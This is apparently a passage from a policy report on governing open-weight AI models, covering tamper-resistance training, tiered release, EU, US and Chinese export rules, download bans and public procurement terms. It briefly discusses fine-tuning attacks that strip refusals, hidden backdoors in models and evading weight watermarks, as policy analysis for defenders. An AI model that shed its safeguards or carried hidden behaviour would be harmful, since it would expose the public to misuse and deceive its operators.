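Tamper-resistance training aims to make a safeguard harder to undo. In one common approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work less well. Inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

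One new approach suppresses knowledge while the model is still learning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data, then used some of it in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

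| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of text needed for recovery by about 20, while unlearning after training hardly helped. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that governments worry about are far larger, but nobody knows whether the trend continues. Also, 2.09 million tokens is only about 16 long books of text. These counts aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery.

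For now, a developer that trains a model from scratch should filter out clearly defined dangerous material, but expect this only to delay attackers. A public body that adapts someone else's model inherits whatever knowledge it contains. It should ask what the original developer filtered out, although it may not get an answer. Casper and colleagues examined ten model families, and the developers of only six mention choosing training data for safety, some of them in no more than three sentences.

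### Choosing the form of release

Since no safeguard built into a model's weights is reliable, the developer's strongest control is deciding who gets the weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, in which a model becomes more widely available as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model is above a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should keep the model to itself.

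The framework by Tse and colleagues is more detailed. It asks developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after expert modification and how well society could withstand the harm. The answers place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the evidence must show | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have stripped of refusals or trained to do harm | Weights for everyone, with documentation and a way to report problems |
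| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra precautions | Gradual release, downloads for approved users, or a hosted service while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in biology or cyberattacks | No release until the developer has reassessed the model |

The amount of testing depends on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind needs only a simple evaluation. Tse and colleagues also set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer can still control a hosted service after release.

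The yellow options are not equally safe. A developer can cut off a hosted service at any time, but gated weights become open if a single approved user leaks them. Gated downloads therefore suit models that would do limited damage if they leaked. Researchers should use more dangerous models only on the developer's machines.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, used a delayed release for GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders a chance to prepare, but it couldn't make the weights harmless, as GLM-5.3's later results in Irregular's hacking tests showed.

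How much it helps to delay a release depends on what defenders do with the extra time. A few weeks' notice would be enough to patch the most important systems, but not to clear the backlog of flaws reported to open-source maintainers. A developer that delays a release for security reasons should therefore pay for repairs in the meantime, or at least supply proposed fixes.

### Objections to tiered release

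A fair criticism is that nobody knows where the thresholds should be. *Beyond the Binary* gives no numbers and leaves setting them largely to government safety institutes, while Tse and colleagues rely on an overall judgement. Better tests may not resolve the uncertainty. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

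Developers must decide whether to publish a model under uncertainty, and publishing is the only choice they can't reverse. When a result is close to the threshold for release, waiting unnecessarily usually does less harm than publishing by mistake. This reasoning could justify withholding every model forever, so the developer should say in advance which results would allow release and when it will next review the decision.

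Gated access can also exclude the people who gain most from open weights. Tse and colleagues say openness lets people adapt models to neglected languages, run them without a reliable internet connection and develop AI in poorer regions. An approval process run by a company in a rich country may favour famous universities over a small laboratory in Kampala. It also exposes foreign governments to a sudden loss of access like the one that followed the US order on Fable 5. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that strict safety rules may eventually leave most of the world without some models.

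A fairer process for granting access would judge applicants on what they plan to do and how well they can protect the weights, regardless of nationality or employer. Regional bodies could approve applicants, and developers could give those approved free computing time, since a large model is useless to a laboratory that can't run it. Independent safety researchers also need a written promise that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith tests. Casper and colleagues say some major developers don't consistently offer one. Some people would still be excluded, which is a good reason to restrict only the few models that pose serious new risks and to keep publishing the rest.

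The strongest objection to withholding a model's weights is that a rival may soon publish something similar. This is mostly right for a developer in the middle of the field, which would do more good by documenting its model well than by withholding it. But when the leading developer withholds its weights, defenders get time to find and fix flaws, about five months in the case of Mythos 5. Publishing those weights at once would have given attackers the model and rivals a better starting point.

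Acting alone, even the leading developer can only gain time. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards for when a model is safe enough to publish, so that one company can't release what another has judged too dangerous. Voluntary standards would help only if the main Chinese and American developers followed them. It is promising that Z.AI helped write a framework, but in the same month that it appeared, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the UK's hacking tasks.

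### Planning for what follows

After release, a developer can still learn something about how people use its model. Tse and colleagues suggest watching public hosting sites for altered copies and looking at misuse of similar hosted models for signs of what people may be doing with downloaded ones. Some developers hide a mark in the weights to help trace copies. According to Casper and colleagues, common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current marks undetectable, so the marks are more useful for studying ordinary use than for catching a careful attacker.

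The developer should repeat its safety tests before publishing a new version with different training data, better tools or more ability to act on its own. If someone discovers a serious danger in a version that is already public, the developer can stop hosting it, ask other sites to remove it, warn security agencies and offer a safer replacement.

A state-funded project should prepare for this before it publishes anything. It needs a named person to receive reports, contacts at the main hosting sites and the national cyber security agency, and a list of the public bodies that run its model, so it can tell them when a safer version is available.

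## Comparing the laws and export rules that govern open weights

Developers still mostly decide which weights to publish, but governments are starting to limit that choice. The EU puts extra duties on the most powerful models, open or closed. The United States places few restrictions on published weights but controls the chips that run them. China has proposed export licences for advanced AI, with a quick route for open releases. As of early December 2026, none of the three had a general ban on publishing or downloading weights. A country that relies on open models can keep using the copies it has, so these rules mainly affect which new models it can get.

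| | Binding now | Voluntary | Proposed, or not yet applied | What it means for a country that relies on open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, with fewer for most open ones | A code of practice for developers | Rules for high-risk systems | Ordinary fine-tuning brings few new duties |
| United States | Bans on some Chinese models in government systems; export licences for advanced chips | Government tests of leading closed models before release | Sanctions or trade restrictions on Chinese developers | Weights remain available, but some countries need a US licence for the chips |
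| China | Registration before some technology exports | – | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published models remain available, but a developer may need a licence to install an unpublished one abroad |
| International texts | Nothing | The Global Digital Compact and an APEC statement | – | Political support, but no right to anyone's weights |

### European Union

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

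Developers of open models don't have to provide the documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify for these exemptions, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes large users negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify because it requires large hosting companies to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

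The exemption is based on the assumption that published material contains the information people need. It can leave a ministry that builds on an exempt model worse off, because the ministry has no legal right to the information that a closed model's developer must give its customers.

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble says developers may find it harder to take safety measures after releasing a model openly.

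A common estimate of the computation used in training is

calculations = 6 × weights in use × training tokens

This gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is below the threshold, but a successor with twice as many weights, trained on the same text, would be above it.

A public body that modifies a model usually doesn't take on the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines treat it as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the body doesn't know that figure, it can generally use a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. The first stage of SEA-LION 4.8's training used about 2.4 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the lower limit. The child benefit agency's fine-tuning would use far less.

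This rule is sensible for ministries, but it also exempts people who publish a copy of a model with its refusals removed, because removing them takes very little computation. The amount of training a modification involves is a poor measure of how much danger it adds.

As the operator of a service, the agency must also tell parents that they are talking to an AI system, however open the model is. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, don't apply yet. When they do, an open licence won't exempt the agency.

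The duties on model developers began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

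The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the order wouldn't remove copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. A fine would be hard to collect from a Chinese developer with no business in Europe.

### United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing them. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, which developers submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt at first, though the government may want to review them if they make a major advance.

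The report relies on unnamed people who spoke to US media, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. If the report is right, the American approach is almost the reverse of Europe's. The government tests models that developers can still fix or withdraw after release, but not those they can't. This gap matters less while American open models trail the closed ones. But it would be a serious weakness if an American company published weights as capable as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

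The clearest limits on Chinese models apply to government systems. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and states including Texas and New York have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. These rules don't stop a private company from downloading the weights.

In July, the administration threatened to go further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, were "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the list. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that none had been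 added over distillation by mid-October. Instead, government bodies were restricting purchases, and Anthropic was making its models harder to copy.

Adding a company to the Entity List wouldn't make its models unavailable. The list restricts exports, such as chips, to the company, but doesn't forbid people to download what it publishes. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025, but the company has continued to publish its GLM models, and American companies such as Hugging Face have continued to use them.

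For many countries, American rules on chips matter more than those on weights. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government cites the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Data centres elsewhere also need a licence for such chips if they provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies.

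Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all have national language projects built on open models. They can still download new base models, but may have to wait for permission to buy the machines to run them. The export rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, so renting from an American cloud company may be easier, but that would again put a ministry's data within US legal reach.

### China

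On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Companies would be barred from exporting the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

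Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives more detail in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. A model trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, would be prohibited, whatever its size. One trained on the less sensitive "important data" would be restricted. Agents above a certain level of performance would also be restricted, or prohibited if they were mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

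The draft also has numerical tests, including whether a model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The threshold for training calculations is ten times the EU's. If size alone were enough, Kimi K3 would count as restricted, since the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says it has 2.8 trillion weights.

Suppose a ministry in another country wants to use a restricted Chinese model. Under the draft, what happens depends on how it gets the model:

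- If the weights are already public, the controls don't apply.
- If the ministry uses the model through a website, an app or the developer's hosted service, the controls don't apply either.
- If the developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, it needs an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry says officials will issue almost as soon as a company applies.
- If the developer installs an unpublished model in the ministry's own data centre, it needs an export licence. Lower-risk arrangements, such as the developer's own cloud service abroad, can qualify for an automatic one.

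The rules therefore favour open releases over private installations. A ministry that wants a Chinese company to adapt and install its newest model could wait longer than one that downloads a published model and does the work itself.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. Since 16 October, however, the ministries' announcement has already required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

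AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that the two companies won state approval. The original post by 玉渊谭天 says only that they completed registration, then released their technology openly and licensed it abroad. Officials can refuse an approval, whereas the announcement describes registration as a way to collect information. Open releases have continued under the temporary rule. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

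The Chinese government has so far been more lenient than some of its advisers wanted. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that the law professor Chen Bing made at a Supreme People's Court meeting in May. Developers would only have to notify the government about basic models. Advanced models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive would generally stay private. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model that could help people make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The October draft also uses tiers, but it gives advanced open models an automatic licence rather than requiring a full assessment.

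Cheung and Wang argue that open releases benefit China by winning users abroad, helping Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models and partly making up for a shortage of computing power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance these benefits against security. He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors online activity closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly trigger one.

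Automatic licences would make a crackdown easier, because officials could start refusing applications or move a technology to the prohibited group. The commerce ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July. Members' access to Chinese technology could then depend on good relations with Beijing.

### International texts

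UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In it, they count open AI models among digital public goods and promise to develop and share safe ones. The compact isn't a treaty, and it gives a ministry no legal claim against a developer that stops publishing or a government that blocks an export. The same is true of the July 2026 statement by APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies including the United States and China. APEC works by consensus, and its statements don't bind members.

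In September 2026, the United States and China also set up a direct dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If they ever agreed on which weights are too dangerous to publish, their agreement could have more effect than either text, because most of the leading developers are based in those two countries.

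### The industry letter and the case for restriction

On 24 July 2026, a day after the US threats against Chinese developers, more than 200 companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, argued that open weights increase competition, let customers control their data and help defenders find and fix flaws. They asked the government to pay for shared datasets and computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

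The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that a few closed suppliers would be single points of failure. The Fable 5 shutdown supports the second point. The signatories also have a lot to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell hosting.

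Uren gives the security case for restriction. He expected that open models, whose safeguards are easily removed, would soon be able to carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro have since made that worry more credible. But Uren opposes a ban on foreign open models because American companies need cheap, private models that will analyse an attack.

An article in Tech Policy Press similarly opposes bans, calling them "a terrible idea". But it argues that open models should be part of the US government's risk review, and that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release.

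The letter makes a stronger case against banning open weights altogether than its opponents make for a ban. Its case for tying safety rules to "real and demonstrated harms" is weaker. That approach works for a hosted model, because the developer can correct it after the first incident, but by the time an open-weight model has caused demonstrated harm, it is too late to withdraw it. Requiring tests of the few most capable models before release would leave almost everything the letter defends unchanged.

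### A ban on downloads

A government could ban downloads of certain models, such as all those from China. Large companies and public bodies would mostly obey, and sites such as Hugging Face could remove the files. This would reduce the risk that a hidden backdoor reaches an important system. It would do much less to stop attackers, who have no reason to obey and would need only one remaining copy.

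Even very large models are easy to copy. Stored at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and downloads in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 18 chips are needed just to hold the weights. Renting 18 costs about $49 an hour at October's price.

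A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them at a dangerous scale. That is true of a lone hobbyist, but a criminal group could easily pay $49 an hour for computing power.

A ban would also have to define what counts as the same model. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or an adapted version hosted in Europe. He works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the difficulty is real. Developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Banning them all would block many harmless tools, but people could get around a ban on just the originals with a little fine-tuning.

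A rule for government systems is much easier to enforce, because an agency knows what it buys and can inspect its own machines. It also addresses the best security argument for a ban, which is that a model running public services could have hidden behaviour.

An American ban on a model wouldn't directly bind a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia. But the ministry could lose access to files on American sites, and an American cloud company might refuse to run the model. A verified copy on the ministry's own storage would protect it against losing access to the files, but not against the cloud company's refusal.

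### Free-speech objections in the United States

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects publishing, and courts have applied it to software. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled this requirement unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

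Courts have not settled whether this reasoning covers weights. Unlike source code, weights are billions of numbers in which nobody can read an idea. But researchers publish them so that others can study and test them, much as they publish data. Courts also allow limits on what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its message.

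A ban on downloading foreign models raises the separate question of what Americans may receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad. If officials justified a ban by pointing to Chinese censorship in a model's answers, it would look uncomfortably similar to that law.

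In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States, mainly because of the data TikTok collected about Americans. That argument is weak for a downloaded model, which can run without sending anything to its developer. To justify a similar law for such a model, the government would need other evidence, such as a demonstrated backdoor.

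Sanctions face a further obstacle because the main US sanctions law doesn't let the president block trade in "informational materials", and a developer or user could argue that weights qualify. A narrow rule based on tests of a model's capabilities, with quick review by a judge, would probably have a better chance in court than a ban based on where the model came from.

### Export licensing

A licence requirement works best before publication, when the government has one identifiable company to deal with. The US government can act quickly. It imposed the licence on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter to a single company, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Officials might try the same with an American model whose developer is about to publish the weights, though the developer could challenge the order as a restriction on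 speech.

In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That conclusion is too broad after the Fable 5 order, but it seems right for weights that are already public. China's draft also exempts published technology.

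When only one country requires licences, developers elsewhere can supply models instead. One article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models will be porous, and another on the same site warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models. Such a shutdown might also leave the many national projects that adapt American models without the next Llama or Gemma.

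Licensing would be most useful if the United States and China both applied it to the same small group of models, such as those that can carry out a whole cyberattack on their own. Huang's proposal suggests some Chinese scholars would support this. For now, the two governments' lists serve different purposes, and neither stops the other country's developers from publishing.

Chip controls can still have an effect after weights are public, because people need hardware to run the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one of the few chokepoints left, but controlling them is a crude measure. A licence requirement can delay a health ministry in Jakarta as much as a front company for hackers, and it does not stop anyone from using small models that run on a laptop.

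### Duties on hosting companies

Instead of downloading a large model, many users pay a company to run it. That company can see who its customers are and, if its contracts allow, what they ask. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the law and economics blog *Truth on the Market*, opposes export controls and argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

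A law could require companies that host open models to check the identity of customers who use the most capable models heavily, run filters, close accounts used for attacks and warn other hosts. Each measure would restore some of the control that a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

Sites that store model files need different duties, such as removing copies built for abuse, because they don't see how people use a model after downloading it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, once the subject reports them. This law covers the images rather than the models that make them, so it remains useful however many copies of a model exist.

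If an attacker avoids these hosts by running the model on rented chips, the cloud company sees a payment and a busy machine, but usually not the prompts. Identity checks might help the police trace the attacker afterwards, unless the attacker used a stolen account or rented from a company in a country that doesn't require these checks. None of these controls would reach people who run small models at home.

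Monitoring also reduces privacy for honest customers. A child benefit agency, for example, may have chosen an open-weight model so that nobody outside the agency could read parents' questions. The law could let hosts rely on automatic checks for verified public bodies, with strict limits on who may read flagged requests and how long the host keeps them. It could also exempt an agency that runs the model only for itself, since the agency already controls who uses it.

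## Setting conditions for public buyers, operators and funders

A ministry can decide what to buy, what tests a system must pass before launch and who must put things right when the system harms someone, though it can't decide which weights Moonshot or Meta will publish. Development banks and donors can attach similar conditions to their money. These conditions work best when they are specific and the ministry has staff who can check them. Certification as a digital public good helps buyers find open software, but the official registry lists only three AI systems, so for now it is little help in choosing a model.

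### Whether public AI needs open training data

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group of governments and other organisations, certifies open systems that meet the nine requirements of its Standard. These include an open licence, clear documentation, compliance with privacy law and design that avoids harm. The Alliance began accepting AI systems in May 2025. According to Mirón Torres, the Alliance's chief technology officer, developers must publish a system's code, its weights and all its training, validation and testing data under open licences.

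The Standard's data rule is stricter than even the top class of the Model Openness Framework. Most web pages carry no open licence, so a developer that trained a model on them might fail the Standard even after publishing every page it used. The rule is also stricter than the Alliance's own expert group recommended. Where developers couldn't publish all their data, the group would have accepted samples, artificial data or instructions for requesting access.

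The Alliance defends its rule by arguing that several of its other requirements mean little without the data. For example, a government couldn't rebuild the model if the developer abandoned it.

In their June 2026 United Nations University report for the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich and colleagues propose that certifiers use the Model Openness Framework to describe how open each part of a system is, rather than as a pass-or-fail test. They also propose a formal route to certification for systems that depend on sensitive data. An institution such as a data trust would control access to the data. It would have to state its legal authority, who represents the people in the data, who may use the data, how those people benefit and who is responsible for misuse. A hospital group could then seek certification for a diagnostic model without publishing its patients' records.

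The researchers reviewed earlier work, held a workshop with 25 people and interviewed 21 specialists. In January and February 2026, they then surveyed 37 experts recruited by email and on LinkedIn. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of free access without third-party interference at 4.70 on average, being open source at 4.38 and being free of charge at 4.03. Being free of charge mattered more to respondents from countries less prepared for AI (4.46) than to the others (3.79).

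The survey is weaker evidence on whether openness conflicts with public benefit. Respondents who gave more weight to open source tended to give less to public benefit, and Stinckwich and colleagues infer that maximum openness can work against safe, useful results. But with 37 respondents, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and about two of the 45 possible pairs among the ten attributes would pass that threshold by chance. Even a solid correlation would only show what the respondents value, not what happens when a developer publishes its data.

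The interviews better support a flexible rule, because the experts gave concrete reasons why some developers can't publish everything, such as privacy and copyright. The experts also disagreed about whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good. Of the 20 who discussed it, nine said yes, four said no and seven wanted to extend the existing definition. The Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, plans to submit its own software for certification, so it has an interest in a standard that its projects can meet.

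In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied for the Alliance two days before the report's official launch. They insist that a system either is a digital public good or isn't. They concede that the rule excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but they would rather develop better ways to govern such data before relaxing the rule. The Alliance was reviewing the rule at the time. In November, Kazakhstan agreed to test ways of sharing public AI systems with the bank and the university. The tests will use Kazakhstan's own services as cases and should provide more practical evidence than another survey.

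In a foreword to the university report, Tshilidzi Marwala writes that no AI system had qualified, although the report's summary refers to "very few". The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* has listed three AI systems among 243 digital public goods. The Alliance had certified 241 goods at the beginning of 2026 and 259 by November, so the three AI systems probably qualified fairly early in the year, perhaps before the report came out. Certification lasts one year, after which the Alliance reassesses each system.

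Three systems are too few to give a ministry much choice. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), also writing for the Alliance, suggest that the data rule may be easier to meet for small models built for one task. That seems right, because a team training a model to recognise crop diseases can take and publish its own photographs, while a general language model needs trillions of tokens of other people's writing.

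Publishing data can also harm those who publish it. In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance released guidance for open projects, many of them run by volunteers, whose computing bills had grown because AI companies' programs were copying their material on a large scale. A community that records its language for a public model may see a company profit from the recordings and give nothing back. Governed access could prevent this, but under the current rule the model would then lose its certification.

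The Alliance has good reason to keep its label strict, since buyers learn more from a label with a clear meaning. But governments and funders shouldn't require the label for every model they pay for, because doing so would rule out nearly all models. A separate label for systems with well-governed private data would meet most of the university report's aims without changing what the existing label means.

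### Terms to put in the contract

A buyer can use parts of the Standard even when no certified model meets its needs. The Alliance requires developers to document a model's intended uses, test results, known weaknesses and data sources, and how they tested it for bias and security. A ministry can ask every bidder for the same information. If a bidder won't say what the base model was trained on, the ministry at least learns of that gap before it signs the contract.

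For an AI service, the contract also needs to cover more than code, documentation and passwords. To be able to change suppliers, the ministry should own or have permanent rights to:

- the adapted weights, as far as the base model's licence allows
- the examples used for fine-tuning
- the test questions, with the answers that staff have marked
- the written instructions that the model receives with each question
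- the logs, in a published format

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when buying AI, for example by requiring suppliers to make data and models portable. Smaller governments can copy these terms, although a large supplier has less reason to accept them from a small customer.

A ministry can include the risk of lock-in when it compares prices:

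expected cost = setup + yearly fee × years + probability of switching × cost of switching

In an invented example, one firm charges $400,000 for setup and $100,000 a year for five years. It keeps the fine-tuning examples, so changing supplier would cost $600,000. A second firm charges $500,000 for setup and $110,000 a year but hands everything over, which reduces the switching cost to $100,000. Without switching, the first offer costs $900,000 and the second $1.05 million. If the ministry thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will switch, the expected costs are $1.14 million and $1.09 million, so the second offer is cheaper. The expected costs are equal if the chance of switching is 30 percent.

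The ministry should run its own tests before paying for the finished service and again whenever the supplier changes the model. The contract could require 30 days' notice of a change and let the ministry stay on the old version if the new one fails. The ministry should publish some of its test questions so that bidders know what to expect, but keep the rest secret because a supplier could otherwise train its model on the answers.

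The contract should also cover the cost of connecting the service to existing systems. The Alliance mapped where governments use 18 open-source systems and found 244 active deployments in 103 countries. Ten countries used several systems meant for digital public infrastructure (not counting DHIS2), but the Alliance could confirm working connections between them in only three: Ethiopia, Tonga and the Philippines. In Tonga, a birth recorded in the civil registry automatically updates the national ID system. A ministry that pays only for installation may get a benefits assistant that can explain the rules but can't check whether a claim has arrived.

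Every extra condition adds work for suppliers. Large companies have lawyers and compliance staff to answer long questionnaires, but a local firm with six programmers doesn't. Stinckwich and colleagues warn that certification could likewise favour well-funded developers over small teams working in the public interest. A ministry can reduce the problem by asking for less paperwork when a mistake would do little harm. A tool that sorts incoming letters needs fewer documents than one that tells parents whether they qualify for money.

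### Responsibility and redress

When a public AI system makes a mistake, each organisation involved can blame another. The developer of the base model doesn't know how the ministry uses it, the ministry may not understand why the model failed, and a parent who got the wrong answer may have nobody to complain to. Certification doesn't solve this problem. Stinckwich and colleagues cite a criticism that the Alliance relies on shared norms and has set no binding duties for the organisations that build and run digital public goods.

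They recommend that each system have a public "responsibility map" listing who must document the data, update the model, respond to incidents, tell users, give auditors access, handle complaints and compensate people. Gimpel and Mirón Torres agree that this is needed but say it is a job for the whole field, not for the Alliance alone. The ministry is in the best position to draw up the map for its own service, because it signs the contracts with most of the other parties. It has no contract with the developer of a free model it downloads, so it should assign any duties that developer doesn't take on to itself or to its supplier.

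A court may hold an operator responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada is a private company. In many countries, wrong advice from an official doesn't entitle anyone to a benefit that the law doesn't give them, so a ministry should promise in advance how it will treat people who relied on its assistant.

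Redress also has to work for people who can't prove that the system was wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s, used yearly income from tax records to estimate what people on benefits had earned each fortnight. It wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people and left them to disprove the debts, often with payslips that were years old. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but an AI system could harm people in the same way. Before an agency reduces or reclaims a benefit, it should therefore have to show why, and a person should check the evidence.

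The UN's safeguards framework for digital public infrastructure gives governments a broader checklist. The UN's technology envoy and the UN Development Programme published it in September 2024. Its 18 principles cover every stage of a system, from planning to daily operation, and include avoiding exclusion, protecting privacy, involving communities, providing remedies and securing long-term funding.

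The framework is voluntary, and there is little published evidence on whether countries that use it harm fewer people. The framework would have more force if funders turned its principles into conditions they could check. A development bank could replace "ensure effective remedy" with a requirement that a complaints office open in every district before the service launches, answer complaints within 20 working days and publish its results. The bank could hold back part of the loan if the offices didn't open.

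### Shared computing and test centres

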